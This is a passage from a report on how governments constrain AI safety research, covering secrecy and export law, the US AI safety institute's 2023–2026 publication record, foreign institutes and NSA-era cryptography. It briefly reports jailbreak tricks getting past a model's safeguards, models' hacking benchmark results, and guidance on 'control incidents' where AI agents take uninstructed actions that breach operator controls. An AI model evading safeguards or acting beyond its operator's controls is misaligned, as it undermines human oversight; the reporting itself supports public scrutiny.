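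Officials need other powers to control research the government had no part in. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. Violators can go to prison for up to two years. Several thousand orders are in force. The act is poorly suited to suppressing AI safety research, because people who find flaws in models usually publish them and don't apply for patents.

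The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is much stricter. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen using library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A researcher who asked a chatbot how to build a hydrogen bomb and wrote down a correct answer might be holding restricted data. No equivalent law covers information about biological weapons or hacking.

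The government tested this power in *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979 The Progressive, a small magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a journalist who had used public sources and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication in March. He was uneasy about restraining the press but thought that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional when applied to the press.

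Export controls cover a wide range of subjects. They can require a licence to send technology abroad, or even to share it with a foreigner inside the United States. Published research is largely exempt, so a scientist who discusses work with a Chinese colleague is better protected if the work has already been published.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged US export controls after officials told him in the early 1990s that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A district judge held in 1996 that computer code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in early 2000, before the court could rule again. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the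 case set no binding precedent.

These cases leave the legal position of AI researchers uncertain. A written finding that a model can help hackers is plainly speech, and requiring a licence to publish it would face serious constitutional objections. A trained model's numerical weights are harder to classify. They are a kind of code, but nobody can read them to learn an idea, as a cryptographer could with Bernstein's program.

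The government can also restrict access to a model rather than the research itself. In June 2026 an export-control directive, separate from the Pentagon's designation, took two of Anthropic's models offline. Outside researchers are still allowed to publish, but while a model is offline they can't repeat earlier tests on it or check whether the developer has fixed a flaw.

A company would have fewer ways to fight such an order than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. Several of Lin's findings against Hegseth depended on the Administrative Procedure Act. The company could still bring constitutional claims.

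### Britain, the European Union and China

British ministers can reorganise an office within their own department without asking Parliament. Parliament can abolish almost anything, and no British court can strike down its statutes. Research grants are somewhat safer, since a 2017 law requires ministers to consider the principle that experts should judge individual proposals. Ministers cannot legally direct the Charity Commission, which regulates most research charities in England and Wales.

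British officials who speak out have a better constitutional argument than their American counterparts. British courts must take into account the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008) for a government press officer dismissed for leaking letters about political interference with prosecutors. The court weighed the public interest in the leak against the harm and did not treat his official role as decisive. However, the Official Secrets Act 1989 contains no public-interest defence for a tester who leaks protected information.

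The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and academic freedom, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, won two important cases against Hungary in 2020. One concerned a 2017 law that required organisations receiving more than a modest sum from abroad to register as foreign-supported and disclose their larger donors. The government said this would make funding transparent. The EU's Court of Justice held in June 2020 that the law unjustifiably restricted the movement of capital and the rights to privacy and association, and Hungary repealed it the next year.

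The other case concerned a law that let foreign universities operate in Hungary only if their home state had a treaty with Hungary and they also taught in that state. The government said it wanted to prevent fraud and ensure quality. In practice the law hit Central European University in Budapest, founded by the financier George Soros, a frequent target of Viktor Orbán's government. In October 2020 the court ruled that the law violated academic freedom and Hungary's trade commitments. Both cases depended on money or services crossing a border, so a purely domestic takeover, such as Hungary's removal of the Academy's institutes in 2019, is harder to bring before the EU's judges.

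In China a private association generally needs the government's permission to exist. Under the rules on social organisations, most founders must find an official body willing to supervise them before they can register with the civil affairs authorities. Officials can refuse if a similar organisation already operates in the same area, and they can ban an unregistered group and confiscate its property. Because they can decline to register an unwelcome institute, they seldom need to dissolve one. The government presents these rules as a way to keep order and prevent fraud. Since 2017 foreign non-profits have had to register with the police or obtain approval for temporary activities. China's constitution guarantees freedom of association and of scientific research, but its courts do not strike down laws for violating it.

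### How long relief takes

Legal protection is worth more to a research body if the body still has its staff when it wins.

| Dispute | Government acted | First court order for the challenger | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Progressive | March 1979 | None | Government dropped the case in September 1979 |
| Bernstein | Early 1990s | 1996 | Looser rules in 2000 |
| Alliance for Open Society | 2003 | 2006 | Victory in the Supreme Court in 2013 |
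| Central European University | April 2017 | October 2020 | Had moved most teaching to Vienna in 2019 |
| Anthropic in San Francisco | February 2026 | March 2026 | Judgment for Anthropic in August 2026 |
| Anthropic in Washington | March 2026 | None | Loss in September 2026, request for rehearing pending in November |

Central European University stayed in Vienna even after a ruling in its favour removed the legal obstacle to operating in Budapest. It had already built a new campus and had little reason to trust the government that had driven it out.

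The quickest remedy is a temporary order that suspends the government's decision while the case continues. Anthropic got one in San Francisco 17 days after it sued. In Washington, judges accepted in April that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but refused to intervene, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. A non-profit that challenged a secrecy order might well lose on the same reasoning, because its losses would be even smaller.

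Anthropic could also afford to wait. More than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, but it had plenty of other customers and could pay for two lawsuits at once. A team of fifteen with enough money for six months could not afford to wait. Its best researchers would have other offers within weeks, and a judge who ordered the government to restore the team's grant could not order them to come back. In 1953 Astin's supporters got his dismissal suspended in 24 days without going to court.

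## The record of government AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

The US institute has no statute of its own, so the Commerce Department could rename it, replace its head and restrict its reports without asking Congress. Officials did all three between June 2025 and October 2026. The institute kept testing models throughout, and it published more after the halt reported in June 2026 than most accounts suggest.

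### New wording and a new name

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director the following February and had a budget of about $10m. By December 2024 more than 280 organisations had joined the institute's research consortium, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unsigned wiki.

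In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. It published the results of two such tests, both done with UK AISI, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The American testers reported that publicly known tricks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. So at that stage the institute could publish an unflattering result about a named American model.

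The Trump administration began by changing the vocabulary. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a new research agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". The government removed these terms itself, whereas the scientists in Kempner's survey had removed sensitive words from their own work. NIST also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Trump had called in January for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", so the administration could defend the new wording as removing an ideology. One researcher who spoke to Wired anonymously feared that models which discriminated against people would go unchecked.

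Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Some supporters of strong testing were fairly content. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the institute's attention to security flaws and to the risks of domestic as well as foreign models. Its president, Brad Carson, thought the remaining problem was giving the institute enough money and authority.

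By March 2026 the institute had five areas of work, according to slides from NIST (2026). Two aimed to increase adoption of American AI at home and abroad. The others were competition with China, protecting American AI from adversaries, and the secure deployment of American AI. Only the last plainly covers flaws in American models. The institute did continue some work on such flaws, and in September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the institute's staff had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company had since repaired.

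### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to lead the institute in April 2026. The Washington Post reported that the White House pushed him out after four days. Mitchell, writing in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that he was still onboarding when the department picked someone else.

These accounts may be compatible. New federal employees often spend their first week on paperwork, so Burns could have been four days into the job and still onboarding. A note on Mitchell's article says an earlier version reported that Burns would leave the institute. The more important disagreement is about who made the decision. Mitchell attributed it to the Commerce Department, while the Post and Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in. Both may be right, since the commerce secretary reports to the president.

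A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. A legitimate objection to Burns was that he would have supervised tests of models made by Anthropic, which he had recently left and which was suing the government. But officials could have dealt with that by keeping him out of decisions about the company. If they removed him because they disliked Anthropic, the removal was a purge, even though it affected only one person.

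His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The loyalty-competence trade-off predicts a more loyal and less expert appointee, which only partly describes Fall. He had served Trump before and had experience managing government science rather than building AI models, but he was a serious candidate.

Fall left in July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation, and an official there said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. That seems somewhat inconsistent with the department's April statement, which named him the institute's next director and mentioned no time limit. The administration did not disclose his reasons, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

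Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask what was going on. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he wrote in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House "ousted" him. For the second claim he cited two articles about the institute, but both were published before Fall left. Fall may have resigned under pressure, but the letter is not evidence that he did.

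Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent head within weeks, but in November the Associated Press found that there still wasn't one.

### The June order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on innovation and security in advanced AI. It told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking ability, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The three officials decide how capable a model must be to come under the scheme. The director of the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence, decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Under the order, companies can also voluntarily show the government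 their models up to 30 days before wider release.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while they put the executive order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that the institute was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy, but did not explain the pause.

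Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to allow publication "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's new role but argued that published results help outside researchers, and that the institute's reports had steered American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

Also in June, the government used export controls to take Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, offline. The institute seems to have tested the model involved a few days earlier, but its evaluations had little influence on the outcome, Transformer reported. The government lifted the controls after two or three weeks. Anthropic said at the time that the institute's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The public heard about the test from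 Anthropic and could not read the results.

### Which publications stopped

Readers can check what the halt covered by using the institute's news list on NIST's website and the dates in the two congressional letters.

| Date | Publication | Models assessed |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | Two tests before release, with UK AISI | Named American models |
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek | Chinese |
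| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese |
| 9 June 2026 | *Halt reported* | |
| Between 16 June and late July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese |
| 23 July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Chinese, compared with unnamed American models |
| After 14 August 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese |
| 16 October 2026 | Practices for handling AI incidents, with the NSA and CISA | None |

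The institute published at least three assessments of Chinese models after the reported halt. The first covered GLM-5.2, so it cannot have come out before that model's release on 16 June. Officials had therefore either lifted the halt within weeks or never applied it to Chinese models.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most informative case, because it also contains results for American models. The testers used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and scored how far each model got towards exploiting them. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, and the two Chinese models never did. In a simulated attack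 on a company's network, the American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps and Kimi K3 completed 17. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and did not name them.

Six weeks after the reported halt, the public could read that American models were very good at breaking into browsers, but not which ones. The list on NIST's website includes two pre-release tests of named American models, both from 2024, and none since. This gap is more serious than the June halt and began about 18 months earlier.

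In 2026, the institute's published assessments of Chinese models stopped covering Communist Party propaganda. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the institute to study whether Chinese models repeated the party's talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. The institute's evaluation of DeepSeek that September covered this. In his letter, Khanna complained that the latest assessments did not, and asked whether the institute would test for propaganda in future.

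The Associated Press's statement in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad, because the institute had issued its guidance on incidents only three weeks earlier. The statement is accurate for assessments of named American models, and possibly for all model assessments since GLM-5.3. However, a list of publications leaves out any work that staff wrote but officials withheld, so a larger loss remains possible.

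### The move towards the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its four leaders, none of them from the Commerce Department, were Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the head of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

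By 12 October the institute had its present name, and the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. But according to CNA, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier. If so, the invitation came about two months before Cairncross told the institute to stop publishing in June, which makes that order look less like interference by an outsider.

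The institute was still doing substantial work. Its incident guidance of 16 October sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance draws partly on the institute's experience of testing frontier models. Nothing in the guidance suggests that officials wanted the institute to avoid the subject of AI systems escaping control.

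The critics who spoke to the Associated Press in November were more worried about secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the choice of Clayton and Michael showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would play if companies were also setting up their own evaluations. Technology companies had already agreed to work with independent auditors under September's voluntary accord, Hindustan Times reported.

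### Four explanations

Burns's removal is the best evidence of political control, because his connection with Anthropic is the only reason given in press reports. The June order is weaker evidence, because a leader who silences researchers to protect a policy would normally act after a damaging finding, and there was no obvious one. The institute's last public assessment before the order was of a Chinese model, and its findings suited the administration. An unpublished result on Mythos could have prompted the order, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

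The institute's choice of what to publish looks selective. It published reports that Chinese models are unsafe or inferior, but none on named American models. This difference does not by itself fail the test of equal treatment, because the institute gets access to the models in different ways. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, but the institute sees unreleased American models only under voluntary agreements, and developers might stop cooperating if it published whatever it found. The pattern also began before June 2026.

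The need to protect dangerous findings poorly explains which results the institute published. Officials had good reason to be nervous, since Anthropic itself had at first limited access to Mythos, and a government that finds a way to make a model attack power stations shouldn't publish the method. But an American company can repair its own model before a report appears, so the danger is a reason to delay the report, not to drop it. Meanwhile, the institute went on describing the hacking ability of open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. Test scores give attackers little practical help, but that applies to American models too. The danger of hacking also can't explain why results on Chinese propaganda disappeared. Perhaps the institute had too few staff to do more than quick tests of hacking ability.

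**Rivalry between agencies** explains the timing best. The halt came a week after an executive order that gave the Treasury and two security agencies overlapping work, and one of the officials who imposed the halt was competing for control of AI policy. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Lutnick had meanwhile regained influence through the export controls on Anthropic. If agencies were competing for the institute, the winners should have kept using its research, and they did. Internal testing continued, and by October the institute was writing guidance with the NSA.

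However, rivalry should have stopped flattering reports as well as damaging ones, and the assessments of Chinese models soon resumed. The agencies may have divided the work. NIST describes the institute's task as leading "unclassified evaluations", which would leave classified ones to the agencies named in the executive order.

The three officials' move may be a promotion for the institute, which could gain from being close to power. The institute lacked influence before, although it does have a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, according to the Reuters report that CNA carried. If the move is a promotion, the institute should get more money, a permanent head and a say in major decisions. It had none of these by November. The White House had also left it out of Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, which it launched in July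 with the Commerce Department among the participants, NDTV reported. But the officials had moved at most a month earlier, so it is too early to dismiss this explanation.

Burns was most likely removed because of hostility to Anthropic. The June order most likely resulted from competition between agencies combined with a real fear of misuse. The order controlled publication, and it was suppression to the extent that it kept finished findings from the public. State capture remains unproven, because no document or witness has shown that officials changed a finding or steered the research for their own benefit.

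The institute also meets some of the conditions that should make silencing more likely. It has one funder, and the classified programme lets the government keep the knowledge while hiding it. The institute had more allies than one might expect, including a Republican senator, a leading Democrat and OpenAI. But none of them had anything the administration urgently needed, whereas Allen Astin's supporters did in the battery-additive dispute of 1953.

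### Had effective altruists already captured it?

Some critics made the opposite accusation, that the institute had belonged to a faction, the effective altruism movement, since its founding. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In December 2023 leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They objected that the agency had not explained how it would choose the recipients, and warned that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and had not faced enough criticism from other experts.

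Politico connected the letter to a planned partnership with RAND, a large research organisation. RAND had received more than $15m that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close links to effective altruism, for work on AI and biosecurity. The committee's complaint about procedure was reasonable whatever RAND's motives, because a public body that awards funding should normally invite competing proposals and have independent experts judge them.

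In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the institute. Christiano had helped to develop the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and had founded a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. He was also known for thinking that AI had a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. The staff reportedly feared that his links with effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity, and complained that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, was rushing his appointment through. She made him the institute's head of AI safety that April.

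These connections are real, but Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires showing that the movement or its donors deliberately pulled the institute away from its mission. Its original mission was to study serious risks from advanced AI, so someone worried about those risks was an obvious hire, as Gailmard and Patty's model would predict. Christiano's views were a good reason to have sceptics check his work, but nobody has identified a result that he distorted.

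The Trump administration did not treat him as an infiltrator either. He was still head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, according to Transformer, which praises the institute's staff. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so its praise should carry a little less weight than a neutral observer's.

The accusation against Anthropic is about industry capture. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Anthropic and OpenAI a "duopoly" that was trying to eliminate open-source competition, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The institute's reports on Chinese models help both companies, since a warning that a free model is unsafe makes a paid one more attractive. But the White House ordered that work in its AI Action Plan, and the benefit doesn't prove that the companies arranged it. If Anthropic had captured the institute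 by 2026, it gained little, since the government dismissed a former Anthropic employee within a week and took the company's best models offline.

### Britain's new name

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before the United States did. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after both countries had declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not otherwise change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias.

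On the same day, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Britain therefore wanted Anthropic's help and investment while its institute tested the company's models. That is a motive for leniency, but there is no sign that the institute acted on it. According to Transformer, Anthropic's document on Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US institute found.

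The difference partly reflects resources. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times the US institute's staff and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. Transformer's ratio is lower because it adds half of a two-year $10m government loan to the US institute's annual $10m.

UK AISI also shows that a research body can be close to government and still publish. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency, as its interim director. The institute has kept publishing, though it sometimes withholds model names. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, for example, pooled results from more than 30 models instead of ranking them. No statute guarantees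 even this degree of openness, and a future minister could stop publication as easily as an American official could.

### Institutes elsewhere

Other governments have set up similar bodies, with quite different legal foundations.

| Body | Legal basis | Budget | Who appoints its head | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | Departmental decision, no statute | $10m a year, plus half of a two-year $10m loan | Commerce secretary, with reported White House intervention in 2026 | Commerce Department and White House |
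| UK AISI | Part of a ministry, no statute | £66m a year | Technology ministry | The ministry, within agreements with developers |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024, with powers under the AI Act | About €46.5m at its launch | European Commission | The Commission, under the act's confidentiality rules |
| Japan's institute | Government decision, inside a public technology agency | Part of the agency's budget | The agency, whose own head a minister appoints | The agency and its supervising ministries |
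| South Korea's institute | AI Basic Act, inside a state research institute | Part of the research institute's funding | The research institute, under the science ministry | The research institute and the ministry |
| China's AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing institutions, no statute | Mainly its members' resources | Its members, with official support | Each member, under state secrecy and censorship rules |

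South Korea's institute and the EU AI Office have the firmest legal foundations, because legislation provides for their work. A Korean minister would probably need parliament's help to abolish the institute's role outright. But neither law gives the researchers a right to publish what they find. The EU AI Office is also part of the European Commission, which wants to attract AI investment as well as regulate AI. China's association is the hardest to compare with the others. It brings together existing universities and laboratories, so the state can influence it through its members and has little need to control the association itself.

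When one institute doesn't publish its findings, others can partly fill the gap. On 30 October 2026 Japan's institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that the US institute had assessed earlier. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, a private security firm, also tested the model and found that it could complete 3 of 13 simulated attacks, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. The public would therefore have lost fairly little if the US government had suppressed its own report on GLM-5.3.

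UK AISI and private firms can test unreleased American models only if the developer agrees, so they could not replace a report that both the developer and the White House wanted to keep secret. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model on the European market without the developer's consent, but probably not to an unreleased one.

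## Pressure on researchers outside government

Outside researchers can sometimes discover and publish what a government institute withholds. Ministers can't order them to stop, so officials who want to silence them have to use other kinds of pressure. American officials tried several kinds on academic cryptographers in the 1970s and mostly failed. Republicans in Congress had more success with a Stanford group that studied online falsehoods. The group lost most of its staff in 2024.

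### The NSA and academic cryptography

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency had very little competition within the United States in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, which was practical for embassies but not for strangers using computers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this step, now called public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it.

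The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published a practical version, RSA. It relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. Multiplying 101 by 113 to get 11,413 is quicker than finding the two factors of 11,413, and RSA uses primes of about a hundred digits. According to an internal NSA history, government cryptologists had discovered the technique five years earlier and still regarded it as secret.

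*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) sets out the government's serious reasons for wanting to keep cryptography research quiet. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA couldn't break, or notice the weaknesses in their own. American code machines also stayed in use for decades, and published theory could shorten their working lives.

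In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell. He warned that papers on cryptography might break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress scholarship, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. According to the NSA's history, he did act on his own, but he had also been promoting the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under consideration.

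Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, and its staff wouldn't tell him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that publishing was legal. He promised that the university would defend Hellman in court, but pointed out that it couldn't go to jail for him. He advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because Stanford didn't employ them and might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

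In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the patent office ordered him under the Invention Secrecy Act to keep it secret or face prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they hoped to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

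Inman then sought a new law, and the NSA's lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a federal board restrict the circulation of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for violators. The draft was "dead on arrival", according to the agency's own history. President Carter's administration wanted to loosen military control over commerce and academic life, and the Commerce Department was competing with the NSA for authority over civilian cryptography.

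### Voluntary review and what came after it

Inman had more success in person. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called a "dialogue of the deaf" with the faculty, until a vice-chancellor asked them to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group, made up mostly of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, that also included the NSA's top lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members couldn't judge the need for secrecy without seeing secrets, and proposed a voluntary scheme.

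Under the voluntary scheme, authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still ignore the panel's conclusion. Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about working code systems, and that the scheme might be a step towards a compulsory one.

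By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems in two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The compulsory scheme that Davida feared did not come about. Inman later said that the arrangement lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

The NSA's attempt at control failed partly because it started too late. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, some 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. The scientists also had a plausible constitutional argument and a sympathetic press, and banks and businesses would soon need codes of their own. The scientists needed only grants from the government, and they had some choice of funder. When the NSA offered to fund Adleman's research in place of the National Science Foundation, he protested, fearing that the agency would classify his results, and eventually got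 his original grant. But the foundation required him to notify it of any results that might need classifying and to withhold them for up to sixty days while officials decided.

The NSA turned to quieter methods. It already reviewed some of the foundation's grant applications, and had let Rivest's through because the wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Inman now got the Navy's research office to promise to coordinate such grants with the agency. The NSA had also influenced the Data Encryption Standard, which the National Bureau of Standards issued in 1977 for civilian use. IBM had designed the standard with a 64-bit key. The NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a brute-force search was 256 times easier with 56 bits than with 64, and would have been 65,536 times easier with 48.

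Inman said publicly in 1979 that the charge of tampering was "totally false". The NSA's declassified history shows that this was misleading, although it also records that the agency helped to strengthen the standard against other kinds of attack. The bureau had withstood Sinclair Weeks over the battery additive in 1953 and kept its reputation for testing batteries, but on the encryption standard an agency with more expertise shaped the bureau's work without most users knowing.

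National security suffered less damage than Inman had expected, because few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he could do it again, he would ask how quickly the academics could make encryption available to protect industrial secrets. Hellman also had regrets, and came to think that his ego, rather than a fair look at both sides, had driven him to fight the NSA.

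Wallerstein doubted that the review scheme would suit other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the work, and very few papers threatened its mission. AI research as a whole does not meet these conditions, but tests of whether unreleased models can help with hacking or biological weapons nearly do. Few people run these tests, and most of the results would not help an attacker. A voluntary review of reports on them might therefore work, if the reviewers were as competent as the NSA's and authors could still publish over their objections.

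### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory opened in 2019 to study how people abuse social media, from the sexual exploitation of children to false claims about vaccines. In 2020 and 2022 it worked with the University of Washington on the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked misleading claims about American elections. The partnership also reported posts to the platforms, and by its own count the large ones labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the links it sent them in 2020.

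Republicans regarded this as censorship by proxy. The House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government, both chaired by Jim Jordan, alleged that federal agencies had colluded with academics and companies to suppress conservative speech that the agencies couldn't lawfully suppress on their own. In April 2023 the committee subpoenaed the Observatory to find out how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with companies and other intermediaries to censor lawful speech", according to The Washington Times. Committee staff later interviewed the Observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos.

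Stamos and the research manager, Renée DiResta, denied the allegations and called the committee's inquiry an attempt to suppress research protected by the First Amendment. The researchers had no power to remove anything, and the platforms took no action on most of the links they reported. But the Observatory reported particular posts to companies during an election while in contact with federal officials who were worried about the same posts, and it was reasonable for a legislature to investigate that.

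Conservative groups also sued the Observatory or its researchers three times, and Stanford spent millions of dollars on their defence, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a Washington Post report of two continuing lawsuits and two congressional inquiries. The lower count of lawsuits probably leaves out Missouri and Louisiana's suit against the Biden administration, since the researchers had been dropped from it by then, according to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024). The Supreme Court threw out that case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, in June 2024.

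Platformer reported that the subcommittee's requests also covered undergraduates and graduate students, and that the subcommittee published their names. In 1977, Stanford's lawyer had kept Merkle and Pohlig from speaking to protect them from this sort of exposure.

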